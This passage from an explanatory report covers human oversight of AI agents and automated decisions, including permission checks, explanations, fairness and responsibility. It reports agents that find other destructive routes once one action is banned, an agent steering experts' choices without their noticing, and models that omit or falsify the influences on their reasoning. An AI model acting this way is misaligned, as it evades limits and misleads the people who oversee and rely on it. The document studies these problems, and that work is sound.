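Even a well-drawn limit can fail if it bans one action but leaves the agent other ways to do the same damage. Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, become fixed on deleting and recreating it. An agent told only that it may not delete the database looks for another route. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better, he said. Salerno and colleagues similarly want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions with a limit on each agent's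 powers and narrower rules for each task, and a named person remains responsible for what the agent does.

### The last stop

The case for keeping human approval is strongest where nobody can undo the action. Amazon's experience supports it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, March 2026) reported four serious incidents on the company's retail website in a single week, and traced trouble there to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon responded by having senior engineers review AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

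This is consistent with Brandwine's criticism three months later, because a senior engineer who reviews a complete change has more to go on than a user who sees one command at a time. Claude Code's users also seem to engage more with larger proposals. They rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. That doesn't show that they rejected the right plans, and many may only have wanted a different approach, but rejecting plans that often suggests they were at least reading them.

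In Anthropic's own test, its automated check blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands that testers usually let through. If that result holds elsewhere, software can do most of the checking that permission requests were supposed to provide. But when the check lets a command run, the authority comes from the user or administrator who chose automated review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

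AWS's guidance takes a similar position, warning that sending every action to a person for approval leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none puts no limits on the agent. Stopping only for dangerous actions requires someone to identify them beforehand, which is difficult because the same command can be harmless in a test folder and disastrous on a live server.

Designers can also make more actions reversible. The agent that was going to delete 200 files could move them to a holding folder without asking, and the user could restore any she still needed. It would need her permission only to empty the folder. It might ask once a month, with a list of the files and the date someone last opened each one.

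## Interpreting: reading the output in context and giving reasons

Interpreting involves two tasks for the benefits official. She has to work out what the system's output means for the person whose file she is reading, which requires knowing about the claimant and the limits of the system. Later she has to tell that person why the department decided as it did and what could change the decision. To do that, she needs to know how the decision came about, including her own part in it.

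### What a score of 7 means

Suppose that, once the official has corrected the seizure count, the system rates the warehouse worker's ability to work at 7 out of 10. According to its manual, 70 in every 100 past claimants with a 7 were in paid work a year later. That figure may be accurate, but it measures how many claimants were working, while the test in the benefit rules is whether he can reasonably be expected to work. Some of those 70 people may have gone back only because they couldn't pay the rent.

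The official also has to ask who those 100 people were. If most of them had desk jobs, many could keep working despite their seizures, but a forklift driver can't. The form had no box for occupation, so the score doesn't account for his job. It also doesn't account for the fact that he lives nine miles from the nearest town and has lost his driving licence. The 7 is still the right score based only on a diagnosis, an age and a number of seizures, but the official has to judge how far this claimant differs from others with the same details.

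Crootof and colleagues' example of a patient who refuses blood transfusions shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose a system puts the risk of dying from an operation at 2 per cent, or 20 patients in 1,000. Of those 1,000 patients, 100 need a transfusion, and 5 of the 100 die even though they get one. If 40 of the 100 would die without a transfusion, 35 more than with it, the risk for someone who refuses blood is 55 in 1,000, or 5.5 per cent. If the doctor knows only that the estimate assumes transfusion and that her patient would refuse it, she can tell the patient that 2 per cent is too low, but not by how much.

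Her advantage over the system here is one piece of information, which the system would also have if it asked about transfusions. Designers can add that question once somebody has thought of it, but a patient in conversation may mention something that nobody had thought to ask about.

The point at which the person can contribute what she knows also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of planning a car journey with an algorithm. A driver may get a single route to take or leave, or she may start with "I want to visit my sibling", answer a series of questions and be advised to take the train. An official who can only accept or reject a score of 7 is like the driver with a single route. If she can add that the claimant drives a forklift and have the system score him again, her knowledge changes the result.

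The drawback, Chiodo and colleagues argue, is that a process with more human contributions is harder to predict and therefore harder to explain afterwards. A log of who contributed what would help, but the official would still have to explain to the claimant a result that she and the system had produced together.

### Cause, justification and next step

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things: what caused the output, what justifies the decision, and what the person can do next. For the refused claim, they might look like this:

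| Kind of explanation | What the official could write to the claimant |
|---|---|
| Cause | "The system scored you 7, mainly because of your seizure count and the length of your neurologist's letter." |
| Justification | "The benefit is for people who cannot reasonably be expected to work. You lose about four days a month, and your employer has a packing job that you could do on the others." |
| Next step | "If your employer confirms that the packing job isn't available, send us the letter within a month and we will look at your claim again." |

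The account of the cause may be true without justifying the refusal or showing him what to do. The length of a letter may have affected the score, but it is no reason to refuse anyone a benefit. He could ask his neurologist for a longer letter, and the score might change, but the official refused the claim because of the packing job.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that, in medicine, an explanation can faithfully describe how a system reached a wrong answer and the reader may still accept that answer. It cites evidence that specific explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. It also argues that even a faithful explanation of a correct output does not amount to clinical judgement, because a clinician has to apply information from every available source.

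A justification can also be sound without describing what caused the decision. The official might refuse the claim because of the 7 and only afterwards notice the packing job in the file. Her letter would then give a good legal reason that had played no part in her decision. This matters to the claimant, because he might prove that the job doesn't exist, only for her to find another reason.

### What the law requires

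*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European ruling on explanations, from the Court of Justice of the European Union, began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that heard her case, it also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

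The EU court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the agency can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to respond to a solely automated decision and contest it if they don't understand the reasons for it. An agency that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

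The ruling therefore entitles the customer to an explanation of what caused the result, in a form that she can use. It suggests that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Often this won't tell her what to do next. The Austrian court's expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data that the agency should disclose, and a customer who learns that she would have passed if she were 50 can't act on that. She can argue that her age should not count, but the right to an explanation does not by itself oblige the agency to justify using it.

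The ruling covers only decisions that count as solely automated, although after the SCHUFA case these can include a refusal that a lender's clerk has signed. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice, if the organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so in an EU country the warehouse worker could use this right. An explanation of the decision's main elements is closer to a justification than anything in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but Article 86 does not require advice on what to do next.

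It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It appears to apply already, because the AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026 and the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems was aimed at a different chapter. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 before then could expect the department to argue that the article did not yet cover any system.

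Under French administrative rules that go back to a 2016 law, an authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must generally tell them so, even if they don't ask. If they do ask, it must also tell them how far the algorithm contributed, what data it used and how it weighted the data in their case. For fully automated decisions, the French data protection law adds that the authority must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain clearly and in detail how it treated the person. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A French department that fully automates decisions with an algorithm it can't explain is therefore breaking the law, even if no claimant asks for an explanation. But a claimant could receive all the information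 the law requires, including the weights, and still not know whether he has grounds to appeal.

### Are people's reasons honest?

These laws, like judges' duty to give reasons, are of limited use if people's stated reasons have little to do with why they decided. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data.

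The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). They had to make four choices about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Each decision had two defensible options. For example, they could measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

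For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin toss or the instructions.

On the four choices about the analysis, they chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

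The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier tosses alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent that influences the steps of an analysis can influence its conclusion without arguing for it.

The analysts may have been honest. The researchers had asked for a justification, and an argument is no worse because an AI thought of it first. An analyst whom the agent had persuaded to measure the harvest per hectare could sincerely give its argument as her reason. But her answer would leave out the most important fact about what caused her choice, which is that if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have chosen the other measure and given the agent's reasons for that.

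The trial had only one task, with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to take sides. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, so they had little knowledge of farming to help them resist the agent's arguments. An official who has handled benefit claims for ten years might give way less often. But KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, so in ordinary use an agent could push everyone who consults it in the same direction.

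Long before they worked with AI, people gave reasons for their decisions that left out things that had influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

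### Models that leave things out

AI models also omit influences from their explanations. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* recounts that the hints swayed the models but were frequently missing from their chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent.

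Some models give false accounts as well as incomplete ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) discusses an Anthropic study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model sometimes made up plausible steps to support a given answer.

A model may disclose some kinds of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* also describes tests in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A department that tested its system only with harmful hints could wrongly conclude that the system discloses every influence. All these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

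The analysts' 15 per cent and Claude's 25 per cent do not show that models are more honest than people. The analysts' figure is the share of people who mentioned the agent at least once, while Claude's is a share of answers. The analysts had also heard arguments they could adopt as their own, whereas a hint typically supplies only an answer.

A more useful difference is that the department can rerun a model. It can change only the seizure count, from two a month to one, and see whether the score changes. It then learns something about the cause without relying on the model's own account, and can tell the claimant how different facts would have changed his score. The department can't have the official reread the file as if she had never seen the recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues needed 50 people and a series of coin tosses to measure the agent's influence, and even then they could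 not prove what had caused any one analyst's choice.

### Who can act on the reply

An AI system can now write the claimant a clear, courteous letter that refers to his own circumstances, and it may well be better than one from a busy official. But the agent in the trial argued persuasively for whichever side the coin toss gave it. Likewise, a model asked to justify refusing the benefit will write a good letter, and it could have written an equally good one awarding it, so the letter's quality is weak evidence that the decision is right.

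The official can contribute more before and after the letter than in writing it. Before she decides, she can phone the warehouse to ask whether the packing job exists. After she refuses the claim, the claimant may reply that the packing line runs beside moving machinery and that the safety officer won't let him near it. His reply can change the result if she has the power to reopen the claim. But if she is as powerless as Australia's aged-care assessors, and nobody else reads his reply, he gains little from knowing the reasons.

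These advantages depend on how the department divides the work, because it could also let an AI system contact employers and reopen claims. If it keeps those powers for the official, she needs enough time to use them.

She could also make her reasons more honest by recording how she reached them. KIberblick says the researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might have changed if he had made different choices.

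An official who writes down her view before opening the system's recommendation won't necessarily keep to it, as the heart-sound experiment showed, but she will have a record of it. If her notes show that she changed from "award" to "refuse" after opening the recommendation, she can tell the claimant what changed her mind, and he can respond.

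## Building trust: whether a human makes a decision more acceptable

In the invented benefit claim, the warehouse worker accepts the refusal more readily because an official signed it. His willingness to rely on the decision is trust, and the decision is trustworthy if he would be right to rely on it. Legitimacy is a separate question of whether the person or body that decided had the right to do so.

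If the official signed the letter without opening the file, the claimant trusts a check that never took place. Legitimacy is also separate from trust and trustworthiness. Suppose a retired neurologist judges claims more accurately than the department does, and everyone on her street believes her. She is trusted and trustworthy, but she has no right to refuse anyone a benefit. The official has that right even in a month when she gets half her decisions wrong.

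*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises fair machine learning researchers for proposing statistical tests of fairness without asking whether anyone should hold the power in the first place. A system could treat all claimants alike even if the department had no authority to use it.

Experiments can measure whether people see a decision as fair or legitimate, but they can't settle who has the right to make it. These perceptions have practical consequences. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites earlier research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

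### The robot judge

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision always went against him. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether an outsider could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

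In the first experiment, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the algorithm decided. The gap did not differ significantly between the three stories, although one concerned a smudge on a lens and another up to ten extra years in prison. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

A hearing and a decision that people could follow each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. In the bail experiment, an AI judge with both was rated about as highly as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset people's preference for human judges with a better procedure. But human judges can also offer a hearing, and the AI judge is rated lower than a human judge who does.

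*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found the gap again in two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated an algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision eliminated the gap, even when the review was minimal. This effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 264 participants, who rated AI judges as less fair but saw little difference between human judges and human–AI hybrids.

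These results give no sign that the gap is closing by itself, but they can't rule it out, because the experiments used different procedures and samples and did not track the same question over time.

However, people don't always want a human to decide. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person to make the decision, but they rated human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness. A government that asks citizens whether they would accept an algorithm may therefore learn little about how they will feel about decisions that go against them.

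### A person, a hearing or an appeal

The claimant may find the decision more acceptable because an official is present, because he can put his case, or because he knows he can challenge the result. A department could provide any one of these without the others, so it matters which one increases acceptance.

The evidence is mixed on whether a human's mere presence is enough to make a decision seem fair. An earlier version of the 2026 work, summarised in the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), compared thorough and brief reviews by a human judge and found that even a brief one fully closed the human-AI fairness gap. But *Fair governance with humans and machines* compared four levels of human involvement and found that people rated high involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair.

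In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2022) examined the effects of a human overseer and a right of appeal separately. They cite a 2018 survey in which about two-thirds of people considered algorithmic hiring and financial scoring unacceptable, and they wanted to know what would make such decisions seem more legitimate. They showed people short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as which songs to suggest, whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. Participants rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, using a slider scored from −100 to 100. More important decisions seemed less legitimate. In the simplest survey of algorithmic decisions, ratings for hiring and insurance were 47 points lower than those for adverts and music.

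In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), the same researchers used this method to study decisions by public bodies. 294 people rated decisions that a computer program made about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole, and another 305 rated the same decisions made by people.

The table sets their results beside those of the bail experiment. The two scales are different, so the sizes are comparable only within each.

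| What the researchers added | Compared with | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | AI judge | +0.58 (scale of 1 to 7) |
| Hearing before a human judge | Human judge, no hearing | +0.36 |
| Hearing before an AI judge | AI judge, no hearing | +0.23 |
| Professional overseer, public body | Notice that a computer decided | +11.1 (scale of −100 to 100) |
| Professional overseer, company | Notice that a computer decided | −6.5 |
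| Appeal to a review board, company | Notice that a computer decided | +4.5 |

In the hearing before an AI judge, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. People thought even this hearing made the procedure fairer. A human listener seemed to help more in both robot-court experiments, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The overseer's effect depended on who was deciding. In public decisions, it was largest for parole, at 19 points, and close to zero for potholes. In company decisions, the overseer lowered ratings in the survey shown in the table and made no clear difference in three other surveys. People may see an overseer hired by a company as another employee who serves the company's interests, but the surveys did not test this.

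The appeal also had a clear effect in only two of those four company surveys. Unfavourable decisions had an average rating of −4 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 when it mentioned an appeal, but the appeal made almost no difference to ratings of favourable decisions. People considered decisions based partly on race illegitimate with or without an appeal.

Good reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people about the allocation of refugees, daycare places and university places. Reasons that dealt with the individual case improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which largely closed the gap between the two. An official could provide such reasons, but the department's software could also write them.

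### Letting people adjust the result

A small amount of control can make people much more willing to rely on an algorithm. The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). In its first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory could earn a bonus of up to $5 for forecasting how 20 real school pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. They could use a statistical model whose forecasts they knew were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

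Among participants who had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, only 32 per cent chose the model. Among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, as did 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants with the 10-percentile limit moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected people's willingness to use the model.

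The groups that could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because relying on the model was better than ignoring it, even when their changes made its forecasts slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that people's changes to algorithmic forecasts often do make them worse.

However, the participants were using the model themselves rather than having it used on them, so the result applies most directly to the benefits official, who may be more willing to work with a system if she can amend its output. The closest equivalent for the claimant would be a chance to correct the seizure count himself before the department decides. He might then accept the decision more readily, but this experiment can't show that he would.

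### False reassurance

The kind of reassurance that led Dietvorst and colleagues' participants to trust a good model can also lead people to trust one that doesn't deserve it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued that people mostly can't do the checking that oversight policies expect of them. He said these policies therefore give the public a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. He proposed that before introducing an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

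The newer experiments strengthen this objection. If a minimal review reassures people as much as a careful one, a department has little reason to pay for the careful one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Waldman and Martin's survey allows a rough comparison between adding an overseer and reducing errors. Each description included the share of decisions that had turned out to be wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent, which the researchers varied separately from the overseer. An overseer raised approval by 11.1 points compared with a simple notice, and cutting the error rate by ten percentage points raised it by 10.8. A public body could therefore gain about as much approval by hiring an overseer as by sparing one person in ten a wrong decision, even if the overseer corrected nothing. Some participants may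 have assumed the overseer would later correct the mistakes, although nothing in the descriptions indicated this.

One reply to Green is that seeing and talking to a person at a hearing has value even if she catches no errors and the result stays the same. The claimant may want to tell someone what the seizures have done to his life, and to know that she listened. Chen and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who writes that law governs people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own".

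That is a good reason to let the claimant meet an official, but it doesn't justify letting him think she checked the decision. The department could offer the meeting and have her write in the decision letter: "I spoke to you on 4 May and passed on what you told me. The system assessed your claim, and I did not check its assessment." If this letter would reassure him less than her signature alone, that is because the signature would lead him to believe she had checked the assessment.

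### When the system is nearly always right

If people trust a decision-maker because of its track record, they should need the official less as the system improves. But if they mainly want someone to turn to, they will still need her even if the system makes fewer errors.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tried to find out why people preferred the human judge in the bail story. They asked participants how accurate the judge was, whether it had considered all the facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. They estimated how much of the gap in perceived fairness each belief explained.

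| Belief about the judge | Share of the gap it explains |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| John's chance to make his case | 2.0% |

An AI system could come to match or beat people on the two most important beliefs. Waldman and Martin's results also suggest that track record matters, because perceived legitimacy fell steadily as the error rate rose. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered it more for human decision-makers (14.8 points) than for the algorithm (10.8 points).

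The estimates in the table are weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons. They assume that nothing else influenced both participants' beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues admit is a strong assumption they can't verify. Participants still preferred the human after reading one sentence in the story saying that the algorithm was very accurate. A record of correct decisions over several years might be more persuasive, but that is a guess.

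The appeal results, however, suggest that some people would want a way to challenge even a perfectly accurate system. People valued an appeal most when the news was bad, and a refusal is bad news for the claimant even when it is correct. They might value an appeal less if they knew that almost none succeeded. The surveys can't show whether they would, because none included information on how often appeals worked, and the lowest error rate in the survey of public bodies was 10 per cent.

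The evidence moderately favours track record as the larger source of the human's advantage. An official who is only there to be seen should therefore matter less to people as the system builds a record of good decisions. The wish for a hearing or an appeal will probably last longer, though a machine can apparently meet part of the wish for a hearing. This is not strong evidence about real claimants, because most participants were judging stories about strangers and had nothing to lose.

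The benefits department could learn more by randomly offering some claimants a phone call with the official before it decides. An independent assessor could then review a sample of the refusals, and the department could count how many people in each group accepted a wrong one. If the calls made claimants more willing to accept correct refusals and no less likely to challenge wrong ones, the trust the official built would be justified.

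## Bearing responsibility: answering for the outcome

Suppose the official had missed the mistake in the seizure count and signed the refusal. The claimant borrows money for his rent, and eight months later a tribunal overturns the decision. If he asks who was responsible, he could mean any of four things.

| Sense | Question | Likely answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whose actions produced the refusal? | The system recorded the wrong figure, and the official signed the letter |
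| Blame | Who deserves criticism? | The official, if she could reasonably have found the mistake |
| Legal liability | Whom can the law punish or make pay? | The department, which owes him eight months of benefit |
| Answerability | Who must explain the mistake and put it right? | The department's managers, and in the end a minister |

These often fall on different people. A neurologist whose handwriting misled the system helped cause the refusal but may have done nothing wrong. An employer can be liable for a careless employee even if it trained and supervised him well. A minister who took office last week has to answer for a mistake made under her predecessor.

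An organisation can decide in advance who will answer for an outcome, and the law can likewise set out who will be liable. For example, an editor answers for what a newspaper prints, and a court can sanction a lawyer for a false citation. But nobody can assign blame in advance, because it depends on what the person did and what else they could have done. The department can name the official as the person who answers for refusals, but that doesn't establish whether she deserves blame for this one.

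### Twenty seconds a file

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the two conditions for fair blame. For example, Andreas Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely from a suitable set of alternatives.

Suppose the department gives the official 20 seconds for each file, so that she gets through 1,260 files in a seven-hour day. Reading a file properly takes three minutes. She can refuse to sign, so she has some control. But if she reads every file properly, she will finish 140 and leave 1,120 people waiting, and her manager may discipline her.

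She knows even less. Her screen shows "two seizures a year" and a recommendation to refuse, and this file looks no different from the one before. She may know that some of the day's files contain mistakes, but not which ones.

It would therefore be unfair to blame her for missing this mistake. She could still deserve blame for missing one that she could have noticed in 20 seconds, such as a different claimant's name at the top of the medical summary. She could also deserve blame if she signed a statement that she had read the whole file, because that statement was false even where the refusal was correct.

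The manager who set the time limit meets both conditions more easily. He could have asked for more staff or sent her fewer files, and he could have learned that the job was impossible by timing himself reading one. Htin makes a similar point about regulators in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. If the law requires a task that people can't reliably perform, it effectively requires them to breach their duty.

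### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks that with some machines nobody meets the conditions. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it works as described and the manufacturer when it doesn't. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
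3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of what such machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.
5. Giving up these machines is not a realistic option, so society faces a gap.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say the lift had adapted itself since leaving the factory.

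In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the use of a human in the loop to close the responsibility gap. He is discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He says that if an expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, nobody would need the machine.

The benefits department does have experts, and it bought its system to save their time, but it still faces a similar problem. Officials save no time if they reassess every claim, but if they don't, they may know too little to be fairly blamed for the outcome.

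The usual reply to Matthias is that designers, deployers and institutions remain answerable. They can often foresee the kind of failure even when they can't predict a particular one. A lift company can expect a learning lift to strand somebody eventually and add a button that overrides it. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Similarly, the department chose the benefits system, decided how much to test it and set the time limit for reviews.

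Matthias also says he will not usually distinguish moral from legal responsibility, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can make a company pay for damage without finding anyone at fault, and a minister can have to explain something she could not have prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore divide the gap into several separate ones.

There can still be a gap in blame, because a system that everyone chose, tested and supervised with care can do harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This also happens without learning machines. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost. The same answer is acceptable when a claimant is wrongly refused, provided that someone still has to pay him and find out what went wrong.

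### The nearest person

In practice, people often find somebody to blame for a failure, but it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

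Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that attention to those mistakes hid the part that designers, managers and regulators had played.

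In other cases, the operator can be more at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. According to Htin, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

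Unlike the official who had 20 seconds per file, this driver might have prevented the harm by doing the job properly. But Uber had designed a job that required constant readiness and gave the driver nothing to do for the 19 minutes before the crash, so the company was also at fault.

Liability rules can encourage companies to create "moral crumple zones", in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure. Crootof and colleagues point out that a carmaker may escape liability if its software hands control to the driver just before a crash. American regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to act.

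### The USS McCain

Crootof and colleagues also describe an accident in August 2017, when the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let steering control pass from one station to another by accident. The screens showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed when control moved. The crew thought they had lost steering altogether.

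Crootof and colleagues write that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. CBS News' *Former USS John McCain officer pleads guilty after deadly collision* reports that he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty instead of homicide. His sentence was a reprimand and the loss of some pay, according to CNN (2018), and he agreed to request retirement. He told the court, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable," according to Stars and Stripes.

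In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew's mistakes contributed. According to the NTSB findings reported in PassageMaker, the crew could probably have avoided the collision by pressing an emergency button. But ProPublica found that the Navy's manual didn't fully explain how to divide the controls between stations in the mode the crew was using, and that the sailors at such controls are often the least experienced on board.

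| Sense | The captain | The Navy and the system's designers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Chose manual mode | Supplied the controls, the training and the procedures |
| Blame | Controlled the choice of mode, but didn't know what it removed | The Navy controlled the training, and had not clearly told crews about known weaknesses |
| Legal liability | Conviction, reprimand, lost pay | No known consequences for those who developed or deployed the system |
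| Answerability | Answered to a court for his ship | Only the Navy could change the controls on every ship |

The entry on known weaknesses comes from the Navy's own investigators, whom gCaptain quotes. It suggests that the Navy met the knowledge condition better than the captain did.

The captain only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone, because a commander has a duty to learn how his ship steers and he was not the only one to face consequences. CNN reports that the Navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of its 7th Fleet after this and another fatal collision. The people who had designed and bought the controls were apparently never held responsible. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical wheels and throttles, a change no captain could have ordered for the fleet.

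### Clear blame or clear reasons

Whether investigators can work out who contributed what depends partly on how the person and the machine work together. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the person can only let the machine carry on or stop it. The official watches refusals go out and can withdraw one.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine does its work, then the person makes one real choice that settles the result. The system offers the official three possible awards, and she picks one.
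- **Involved interaction:** the person and the machine go back and forth. The system asks her about the claimant's job, reassesses him, then asks whether he can get there without driving.

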